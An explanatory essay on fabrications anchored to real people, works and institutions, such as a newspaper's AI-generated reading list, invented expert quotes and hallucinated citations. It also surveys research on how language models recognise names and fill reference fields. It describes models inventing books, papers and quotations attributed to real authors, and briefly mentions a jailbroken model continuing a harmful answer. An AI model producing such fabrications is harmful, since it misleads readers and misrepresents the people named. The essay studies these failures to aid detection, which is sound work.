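# Why fabrications anchored to real people, works and institutions escape human and automated checking

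## What a fabrication anchored to a real entity is

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a "Summer reading list for 2025" with fifteen books, ten of which were invented and attributed to ten real novelists. Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, which the list described as her first climate fiction novel. Percival Everett, that year's Pulitzer winner for fiction, never wrote *The Rainmakers*, supposedly set in an American West where artificial rain has become a luxury. Both examples come from NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The first real book on the list was the eleventh entry, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025).

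Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check the answers. He sent a first draft to King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers, and King Features apparently accepted it without substantive changes (Beres and Warzel, 2025, *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*). *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same supplement on 15 May, three days before the *Sun-Times*, according to the Inquirer's own article, *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, reviewed the pages. A vice president there told 404 Media that the company had wrongly assumed the supplier would have an editorial process (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*).

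Readers noticed the invented titles. A book podcaster named Tina pointed out the list on Threads, and Rachael King then posted it on Bluesky, where it spread quickly, according to the 404 Media report that Miller (2025) reprinted in *Sun-Times in AI flap*. By then it was 20 May, five days after the list was first printed. Later that year, a reference librarian told 404 Media that patrons were requesting the invented titles (*Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*).

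ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and that writes by doing this repeatedly. The model's parametric memory is whatever it can reproduce from that training without looking anything up. For example, LLMpedia's *EFF*, an encyclopedia article that the model Llama 3.3-70B wrote with no access to sources, gives a founding date and three founders for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Many chatbots can now also search the web, which gives the model a page to copy from.

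Scholarly references, unlike a newspaper's book list, come with a digital object identifier (DOI). A publisher or a repository of preprints (papers posted before formal publication) assigns this code to one document, and it works as a lasting link to that document. Bibliographic databases such as Crossref and PubMed also hold a record of the authors, title, journal and date of each work they cover. In principle, anyone can look up a reference in a minute or so.

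### Real parts that do not belong together

A reference gives an author, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year and, often, an identifier. In a sound reference, these all belong to the same work. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examined a reference that an AI had generated. It attributes a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. No such article exists, but Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. The journal is real, and the volume number suits the year. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

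This is an anchored fabrication, meaning an invented work, quotation or court case attached to at least one real person, work, institution or identifier. Some of its fields are real, but no single work has them all. The real element is the anchor, which on the reading list was the novelist's name.

The pattern also occurs outside references. Elsewhere in the same newspaper supplement, an article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison, "resource management coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park". Ellison told Beres and Warzel that he had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, but had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia. Ellison and the park are real, but his job there and the interview were invented.

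A total fabrication, by contrast, has no element taken from anything real. Total fabrications are rarer than published counts suggest, because researchers often apply the label more loosely. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified a hundred fabricated references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and labelled 66 of them total fabrications with no overlap with any real work. One of the 66 is an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. That journal exists, so by the definition used here the reference has a weak anchor. Ansari's other example, by "J. Smith and A. Patel" in an *International Journal of Financial Technology*, is a total fabrication by that definition, since Ansari found no such authors, article or journal.

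The same caution applies to *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), which reports thirty confirmed fabricated references in the computing education literature. It describes thirteen as entirely fabricated, meaning that the researchers found no matching publication. But they investigated only those untraceable references that named a computing education venue, so each of the thirteen presumably names a real conference or journal.

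A fabricated name is not an anchor just because a real person shares it. The hammock article also quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos", professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, and a paper of hers in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. 404 Media found that the only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a former student who works in advertising. The article was plainly not about her, so its anchors are the university and the journal.

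### Neighbouring errors

People made mistakes in references long before language models, and most of those mistakes are not fabrications anchored to real entities. Denny and colleagues give the example of a reference to a brain-imaging study of prose and code writing, which omits two of the study's six authors from the middle of the list. The remaining names are correct, and a reader can find the paper at once. An omitted name or a misspelt surname makes one field of the reference wrong, but the reference still points to one real work.

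A writer can also give a correct reference to a real source for a claim that does not appear in it. The error is then in the citing sentence. Naddaf and Quill list such discrepancies among the problems that publishers knew about before generative AI.

A misattributed quotation looks just like an invented one, but its words have a real source. If a columnist credits the opening line of Min Jin Lee's *Pachinko* to Allende's *The House of the Spirits*, a search for the line will lead to the right book. In June 2025, by contrast, the technology site WinBuzzer quoted Corynne McSherry of EFF and linked to an article as the source. EFF reported that September that the link was fake, McSherry had written no such article, and the quotation was bogus. The site's editor attributed it to AI tools. That quotation is an anchored fabrication because it has no true author for a search to find.

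### Two hard cases

One of the references that Denny and colleagues found credits David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a 2023 conference paper on AI code generation. The paper exists, and the venue and DOI are correct, but the three scholars, who are prominent in the field, had nothing to do with it. Since the work is real, one could object that this is a bad case of misattribution and not an invention.

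The reference is better counted as a fabrication. It describes a paper by Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox that does not exist, with invented authorship anchored to a real title and DOI. Denny and colleagues reached a similar view. They counted seventeen such hybrids, all with at least some fabricated author names, though seven listed at least one correct author.

Those seven show where the definition is imprecise. A workable rule is to ask whether the wrong field is a damaged version of the right one (a dropped name, a year out by one) or a replacement for it. Some cases are still borderline. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dentistry paper had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dentistry paper's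 authors told Naddaf and Quill that the corrupted citation came from a language model's suggestion, and the dentistry paper's journal later corrected it to cite the preprint. The reference could be repaired like a typing error, but it also described a *Nature* article that never existed. The rule makes it an anchored fabrication, though a careful person could classify it as a damaged reference to the preprint.

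The other hard case reverses this by attaching invented people to a real institution. In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF employs none of them and says they do not exist. After EFF tried to contact the site, it ran a story quoting an executive director, Jared Cohen, who does not exist either. A year earlier the *Arabian Post* had quoted an equally unknown "Linh Nguyen" of EFF.

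In these stories both the speaker and the words are invented, and only the employer is real. They still meet the definition, with the institution as the anchor. The institution also supplies most of the credibility, since a remark on police cameras from an unknown Caitlin Chin would carry little weight without the EFF affiliation. EFF did not establish whether a model or a person made these experts up, but the definition covers both.

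### Three checks

Three separate checks can expose a bad reference. An existence check tests whether the cited work exists, an identity check tests whether all the fields belong to the same real work, and a support check tests whether that work says what the writer cites or quotes it for. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, recommend much the same sequence to people marking computing dissertations. They would run the first two checks on every reference but the support check only on a sample, because it requires reading and judgement while the others need only a lookup.

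The paper "Programming Is Hard" can illustrate which check each error fails. Only the reference with the wrong authors is a real example; the other rows are made up.

| Kind of error | What the reader sees | Existence check | Identity check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "Programing Is Hard", everything else correct | Passes | Passes, allowing for the spelling | Passes |
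| Real source, wrong claim | A correct reference, cited for a finding the paper does not report | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Real quotation, wrong source | A sentence from another paper, credited to this one | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Anchored fabrication: real title, wrong authors | The paper credited to Weintrop, Krishnamurthi and Fox | Passes on a title search | Fails | May pass, since the real paper may bear the claim out |
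| Anchored fabrication: real authors, invented title | The same three scholars credited with a paper nobody wrote | Fails | Fails | Nothing to read |
| Total fabrication | Invented authors, title and journal | Fails | Fails | Nothing to read |

The last two rows have the same results. Anyone who searches for the work itself will fail to find it, however famous the supposed author. Searching a library catalogue for *Tidewater Dreams* would have exposed that entry on the reading list whether it was credited to Allende or to "Jane Doe". An anchor protects a fabrication only from someone who checks a single part and stops there, such as by looking up Allende and finding a novelist, or clicking on an identifier and finding a paper. Ansari describes references whose working identifiers lead to real papers with different titles and different authors.

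### The argument and its rival

A common explanation of why these fabrications get through gives the credit to the anchor. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Language models readily join real names to invented works.
2. People believe a falsehood more when part of it is true.
3. People check one part of a reference, or nothing.
4. Checking software either accepts a reference on the strength of a real part, or flags so many good references that its warnings lose force.

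Ansari makes a version of this argument about peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. A hurried reviewer might recognise a name such as Bengio, see that a link works, or notice that a title suits the topic, and move on. This explanation is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the features of the hundred references that got through. The study did not observe any reviewers or compare these references with fabrications that reviewers had caught.

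The premise about models has some early support. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the model-written citations it could not confirm by how closely they resembled indexed publications, and only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to any. However, more than half were probably real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold. The premise about software also has some support. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references to identify their thirty fabrications, and most of the others reflected ordinary error, acceptable variation or faulty database records.

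A simpler rival explanation is that nobody was checking, so any fabrication would have got through, with or without an anchor. Two of Ansari's hundred references contained unfilled template text, and one gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". Both passed expert review at NeurIPS along with the rest, though neither had a familiar name to reassure reviewers.

The *Sun-Times* affair fits the rival explanation well. Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, who later wrote of the King Features supplements that she "didn't deeply investigate the editions" before approving them. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who concluded that nobody in the chain from freelancer to production staff cared. Sinker included the readers, since two days passed before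 anyone found the problem. But the affair cannot settle the matter, because every known fabrication in the supplement had some kind of anchor, if only the name of a university, and there are no unanchored ones to compare them with.

The two explanations differ over how people check, but the premise about checking is usually stated in a way that fits both. If people check one part, a real part can let the fabrication pass. If they check nothing, the anchor makes no difference and the rival explanation is right. A fair test would give the same people or the same software a mix of anchored and total fabrications. They should catch more of the total fabrications if the anchor explanation is right, and about equally few of each if the rival is.

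Such a test would have to measure what happens at the moment of checking, because after publication an anchor can help expose the fabrication. A real person, unlike an invented author, can object. Cabanac got an automatic alert, and McSherry could say that the words were not hers. PEN America reported that Min Jin Lee, whom the reading list credited with a novel called *Nightshade Market*, announced on social media that she had not written it and would not be writing it.

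## How a model recognises a name without knowing the work

Language models readily join real names to invented works. Research on their inner workings suggests that one reason is that recognising a name and recalling a fact about its bearer are partly separate processes, much as people can recognise a face without remembering anything else about the person. A model that recognises an author but has no reliable memory of the author's papers may name a paper anyway.

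### Recognition and recall

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for every word or piece of a word. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model correctly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The early layers assemble stored information about Obama, the middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers pick out Honolulu.

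Recognising a name is coarser than recalling facts about it. The model's hidden state differs between names it has facts about and names it does not, whatever those facts are.

A model's judgement of whether it can answer a question can go out of date when the model learns new facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on new facts, then tested whether their yes-or-no judgements still matched what they could answer. All seven answered more questions correctly after the training, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, whose answer accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the quality of its judgements fell from 0.739 to 0.519, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

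Fu and colleagues also scrambled the subject of a question and restored the hidden state one layer at a time to find where the original judgement came back. It returned most strongly about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work had located stored facts about one-third of the way through, but in other models, so the results are only roughly comparable.

### The account from Claude 3.5 Haiku

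*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) traces how recognising a name can lead a model to a false answer. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable kind of text, and mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt.

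The first test used a name Haiku did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote that he plays pickleball. This is a reasonable guess for a program that predicts text, since a sport nearly always follows those words. Later training discourages such guesses when the model acts as a chat assistant. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

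The apology came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to almost any chat prompt switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also make it more likely to decline, and these seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

The model therefore answers only when something switches the default off. When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, its features for known entities and known answers activated and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by artificially raising or lowering the activity of features.

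| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | An apology | Raise the known-answer and known-entity features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower the known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise the unknown-name features | No refusal |
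| A paper by Josh Batson | An apology | Raise the known-answer features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Lower the known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually a refusal |

The last two rows concern references. Karpathy is well known in deep learning, and Batson is a less prominent researcher. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Like the "Programming Is Hard" reference, this anchored fabrication combines a real title with the wrong author.

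Several features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. The researchers tentatively interpret this to mean that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this was enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. The effect of lowering those features supports this interpretation.

It explains why Haiku answered at all, but not why it gave that title. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models got a factual question wrong, the name they gave was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong name appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right one did. Either pattern would make a landmark deep learning paper a natural guess for a deep learning researcher.

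The Anthropic researchers concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Raising the unknown-name features should have produced a refusal in the Jordan case but did not. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects.

### Directions for known and unknown names

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. (The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.) They used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers that can be added to the hidden state in a larger or smaller amount. If x is the hidden state, d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and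 a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts, then

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. Training penalises two things, the error in this approximation and the number of amounts that are not zero. The second penalty makes the description sparse, and in practice many of the directions then correspond to something a person can interpret.

Ferrando and colleagues collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs to find directions for recognition. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for directions that were active on one group and not the other across all four types. One direction in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

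As a check, they tested the models on 283 songs released after the training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown direction was active on 53% of the titles and the known direction on 6%. The signal was less clean in Gemma 2 9B, where the known direction was active on 22% of the titles.

The main experiment used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden state as it runs. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer some of them when unaltered, and almost all of them when the unknown direction was added. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write to that direction. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly.

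The evidence on invented answers is more limited because this experiment counted refusals. In one example from the paper, Gemma declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer once the researchers added the known direction.

Another example shows how crude steering can be. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered 2B model answered Berlin, although he was unknown to it by the researchers' test. Moderate steering along the unknown direction made the model refuse to answer, but stronger steering made it describe him as a professional soccer player.

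Recognising a name also affects the separate process of recalling facts about it. Some parts of the model retrieve those facts by attending to the name, and they attend to it more when the name is known. Adding the direction for unknown names weakened this attention even when the name was known.

The larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed similar patterns with smaller effects, and in Llama the known direction did not reduce refusals.

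### What later work confirmed

The clearest replication is Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which used a newer and somewhat larger model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka steered the model on questions about Polish athletes, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 made-up names. The familiarity direction was the difference between the average hidden state for well-known names and the average for the rest. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity cut refusals on the obscure and made-up ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies for all of them.

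Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and mostly turned the output into nonsense, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. But Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it at every word of the reply. The experiment shows that familiarity can control refusal in this model, but it is less certain that it normally does.

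Three models from other families in the study, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, each gave 1,600 answers without refusing once. Yet a simple classifier that read their hidden states could tell real names from made-up ones, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. These models carried a recognition signal, but it did not lead them to refuse. Even Gemma-4-12B, which did refuse, declined more than half the time on real people but only 3% of the time on cities.

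*KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and refusal in ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama declined to answer more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered the hidden state of the small model Qwen3-1.7B along a direction towards refusal on questions it would have got wrong. Most replies then opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening word, without changing the hidden state, worked just as well. In this model, the direction seems to affect how a reply begins more than it affects the model's knowledge.

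### Are famous names riskier?

The Karpathy example suggests that a model lacking a particular fact should be more likely to fabricate it when the name is famous, because recognising the name suppresses the refusal to answer. An obscure name should more often produce an "I don't know".

The condition about lacking the fact is important. The chance of a fabrication is a product:

chance of fabrication = chance that the model lacks the fact × chance that it answers anyway

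Fame should make a model less likely to lack the requested fact, but more likely to answer anyway when it does. Suppose a model lacks the fact for 95% of obscure authors and answers anyway in 20% of those cases. It then fabricates 19% of the time. If the figures are 20% and 90% for famous authors, it fabricates 18% of the time. If they are 70% and 60% for moderately famous authors, it fabricates 42% of the time. These numbers are made up, but they show that fame could have both effects without making fabrication more common overall, and that fabrication may be most common for moderately famous authors.

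Overall, the evidence suggests that models make fewer errors about famous names. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B over 12,000 fill-in-the-blank questions. The model got 95% of the questions about the least popular subjects wrong, compared with 48% for the most popular. Models also appear to fabricate more references on topics where their training data is sparse, according to a review of earlier studies in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

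*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested the effect of fame more directly, with questions that paired a right scientist with a wrong one. Models erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous, the opposite of what would be expected if they were simply drawn to famous names. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% in one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% in one Claude setting. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as those between a person and an institution or field. Haiku's answer about Karpathy also fits that explanation, since the paper it named was in his field.

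However, the errors that remain for famous subjects are harder to prevent. Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that depended heavily on the subject's name from those that hardly depended on it. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" would be a typical error of the first kind, an association error, because Obama has strong links to Chicago. Association errors made up 1% of all answers for the least popular subjects and 14% for the most popular. Inside the model, they looked much like correct recall. When the researchers trained the model to decline to answer, it learned to do so for 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association errors.

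This is good indirect support for the half of the prediction about famous names, but none of these studies included a direct test for authors and papers. Such a test would ask the model for the same kind of fact, such as a paper from a given year, about people of varying fame. It would then compare how often the model declines to answer for more and less famous people, using only cases where the model lacks the fact.

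Some evidence also suggests that models do worst on subjects that are neither well known nor wholly unknown to them. *HalluHard* (2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, including papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models struggled more with the real ones. The suggested reason is that a niche work leaves some traces in the training data, whereas an invented one typically leaves no consistent trace. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models refused less and hallucinated more about places of middling frequency.

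Many cited authors probably belong in this middle group. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and counted a person or thing as recognised only if the model gave a specific correct fact about it. On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher, against 92% for a named machine learning method. A model may well be able to give correct facts about a method but have only a vague association with the person who devised it.

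The evidence is mixed for the half of the prediction about obscure names. In Li and Shi's study, models usually replied "unknown" when asked about gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the prompt had told them to reply that way if they did not recognise the name. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer for 81% of the obscure athletes, 64% of the made-up ones and 24% of the famous ones.

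Kazei's results go against the prediction. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 153 obscure questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. All of its 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model seems to have refused because of the date rather than because it didn't know the answer.

Making a model larger does not reliably fix this. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested coding models with requests involving plausible names for things that did not exist, such as software packages. Of two related gpt-oss models, the smaller fabricated in 79% of these cases and the larger in 80%. Larger models did improve on requests that were impossible in theory.

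Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 types of relation. Models made up answers more often when one simple mathematical rule could roughly convert the hidden state for any subject into the answer, and declined more often when no such rule fitted. A model can therefore decline one question about an unknown name and confidently invent an answer to another.

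Even a refusal may contain fabrications. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 replies in which models had declined to answer questions about something non-existent. Eleven of them included false or invented information about related subjects.

### Longer texts and search

This account is based on few cases. Anthropic's researchers published it for one model, using four named people and one naturally occurring fabrication. The steering experiments used open models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, with questions about athletes, films, cities, songs and general facts rather than who wrote a paper. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may handle unfamiliar names differently.

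The account also doesn't readily cover a reference that a model adds unprompted, halfway through a literature review. In the Haiku experiments, a person supplied the name, and the researchers examined the first word of the reply, where an apology would begin. Halfway through a longer text, the model is already past that first word, and it supplies the author and title itself. The *Sun-Times* list may have been closer to this case, since Buscaglia had asked for book recommendations.

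Models probably refuse less often there. *HalluHard* found that models declined much more often on short questions than in long open-ended writing. This may be because, as Kazei found, refusal depends largely on the opening words. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers tricked Haiku into starting a harmful answer, it was very likely to continue to the end of the sentence or clause once it had begun listing ingredients. A model writing a reference has equally little room to stop between the author's name and the title.

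The hidden state still contains useful information at that point. Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe classifiers that flag invented names and other entities while a model writes. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the classifiers scored 0.90, against 0.71 for a method that measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. This extends the evidence to a much larger model and longer text, but because it concerns detection, it does not establish that recognising a name caused the invention.

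Search lets a model copy a reference instead of reconstructing it, but recognition might still affect whether the model searches. Brzezinka suggests using a familiarity signal to send questions about unfamiliar names to a search tool. A system that relied on this alone would look up Batson and might answer about Karpathy from memory, even though the question about Karpathy was the one that needed a search in the case Anthropic found.

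Models with search still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the web addresses cited by eight search-equipped models were fabricated. For two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, the figure was 10.7%. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. OpenAI's agent might cite only pages it has opened, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside.

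## Which parts of a reference a model gets right and wrong

After a model recognises a name and decides to answer, it must still fill in every field of the reference, and it does much better on some fields than on others. The most detailed measurements are in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked nine open models, without search, for references on 50 computer science topics. Each prompt asked for 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, which produced about 108,000 references.

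They looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a free bibliographic database. If the reference had a DOI, they started from that. Otherwise they searched for the title and chose the best of ten candidates by title, first author and year. They then marked each field right or wrong. When a reference did not fully match, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web and could change those marks, for example if the reference was to a preprint and OpenAlex listed the published version. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

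| Field | Median model, 5 references requested | Median model, 15 requested | Range across models, 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 15.5% correct | 9.1% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Venue | 33.0% | 25.5% | 12.5–38.6% |
| Title | 45.5% | 32.5% | 10.9–40.2% |
| Year | 44.1% | 33.6% | 21.5–40.6% |
| DOI | 27.7% | 20.2% | 6.4–53.5% |
| Everything | 4.3% | 2.3% | 0.4–8.0% |

Every model got authors wrong more often than any other field, at every list length. Chen and colleagues also report that venues were next worst in every case, followed by titles and years. But in their figures, one small DeepSeek model got venues right slightly more often than titles when asked for 10 or 15 references.

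Longer lists were less accurate mainly because of their later entries. The first two references were the most reliable, and the error rate jumped at the third, then levelled off. The models seem to begin with the papers they have memorised best and run out of them quickly. Citation style made no significant difference.

Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of its DOIs right but only 40.2% of its titles. The DOI figures may be too high, because the lookup started from the DOI. A DOI that led to any real paper could presumably count as correct even when the title belonged to another paper or to none.

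### Wrong author lists made of real names

Authors are the field most often wrong, even though fabricated references are full of real researchers' names. A list of real people is still wrong if they did not write the paper. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the wrong names belonged to real researchers, and they give no rule for scoring a partly correct list.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, do give a rule for scoring author lists. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, again without search, to supply it. They counted an author list as correct only if every name matched the surname and first initial of the real author in that position. A model could end the list early with "et al.", but a correct first author followed by wrong coauthors counted as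 an error.

The models produced 7,581 references with a real title and at least one identifier that led to the same paper. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7% of those that could be scored. The typical mistake was a correct first author with the wrong coauthors. Topaz and colleagues call these coauthors invented, but they compared the names only with the paper's true authors, so some may be real people who did not work on the paper.

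Author lists are difficult partly because each contains several facts, while a journal or a year is only one. If a model got each name right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a six-name list entirely right only 53% of the time. Finding the right paper and naming its authors also seem to be somewhat separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those responses and Sonnet in 28.7%.

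Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. Among the references to real works, author lists had the fewest errors (14.9%) and DOIs the most (37.8%). This is probably because the researchers counted a reference as real only if both its title and its authors closely matched a publication, so a real title with entirely wrong authors could have been counted as fabricated.

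Of the 176 references GPT-4o generated, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated and another 64 contained errors, so 56% were wrong in some way. The figure in the paper's conclusion is "nearly two-thirds", apparently because its discussion counts the 77 fully accurate references as the ones with errors.

Linardon and colleagues do not report whether the people named together on the fabricated references had ever worked together. The Language Closet's blog post about the study, *The growing problem of fake citations in academia*, suggests that they may have, but offers no evidence. The reference that *Nature* examined is better documented, since Schleider had published with both Abel and Weisz.

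In the study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated references. Twelve did not work, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. Topaz and colleagues also found real titles with mismatched identifiers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with an identifier for an orthodontics paper.

### How real parts make a false whole

A model can produce such references without copying a false one. Suppose its training data includes ten papers on sleep in shift workers, published by three lead authors in two journals.

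| Number of papers | Lead author | Journal | Type of study in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rossi | A | Review |
| 1 | Rossi | B | Trial |
| 3 | Okafor | B | Trial |
| 2 | Lind | A | Trial |

Rossi wrote half the papers, Journal A published 60% of them, and 60% are trials. A model that learned only these frequencies and chose each field separately would most often cite a trial by Rossi in Journal A, with a probability of 18% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6), but no such paper exists. The four combinations that do exist have a total probability of 38%, so the other 62% of the model's references would be fabrications in which every part is real.

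Real models do better than this because they choose each word based on the words before it. But even a model that had learned which pairs go together could make the same mistake. Suppose Rossi has published in Journal A and has run a trial, and Journal A has published trials, but none by Rossi. A reference to a trial by Rossi in Journal A would then be false, even though every pair in it is real. To rule it out, the model needs to have memorized the individual papers.

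Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe much the same process in computer science, where a model might combine a common author such as Vaswani with a common venue such as NeurIPS. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* suggests that these mixtures vary in how closely they resemble a real paper. Of the references it could not confirm, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles and 4.7% only loosely resembled one. GPT-5-mini had the fewest unconfirmed references of the ten models tested, but 37% of them were the loose kind. This may be because a better model corrects the near misses first.

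### Error signals inside one model

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B. They fed finished references back into the model and trained probes, simple classifiers that take its hidden states as input, to tell right fields from wrong ones. Each probe worked well on its own field, scoring between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. On other fields the scores fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe that could detect a wrong author was almost useless for detecting a wrong title.

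This suggests that the model has no single internal signal for a bad reference, which is consistent with fields going wrong separately. However, models probably represent names, dates and title words differently anyway, and that alone could stop a probe from transferring. The separation was also weaker in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.

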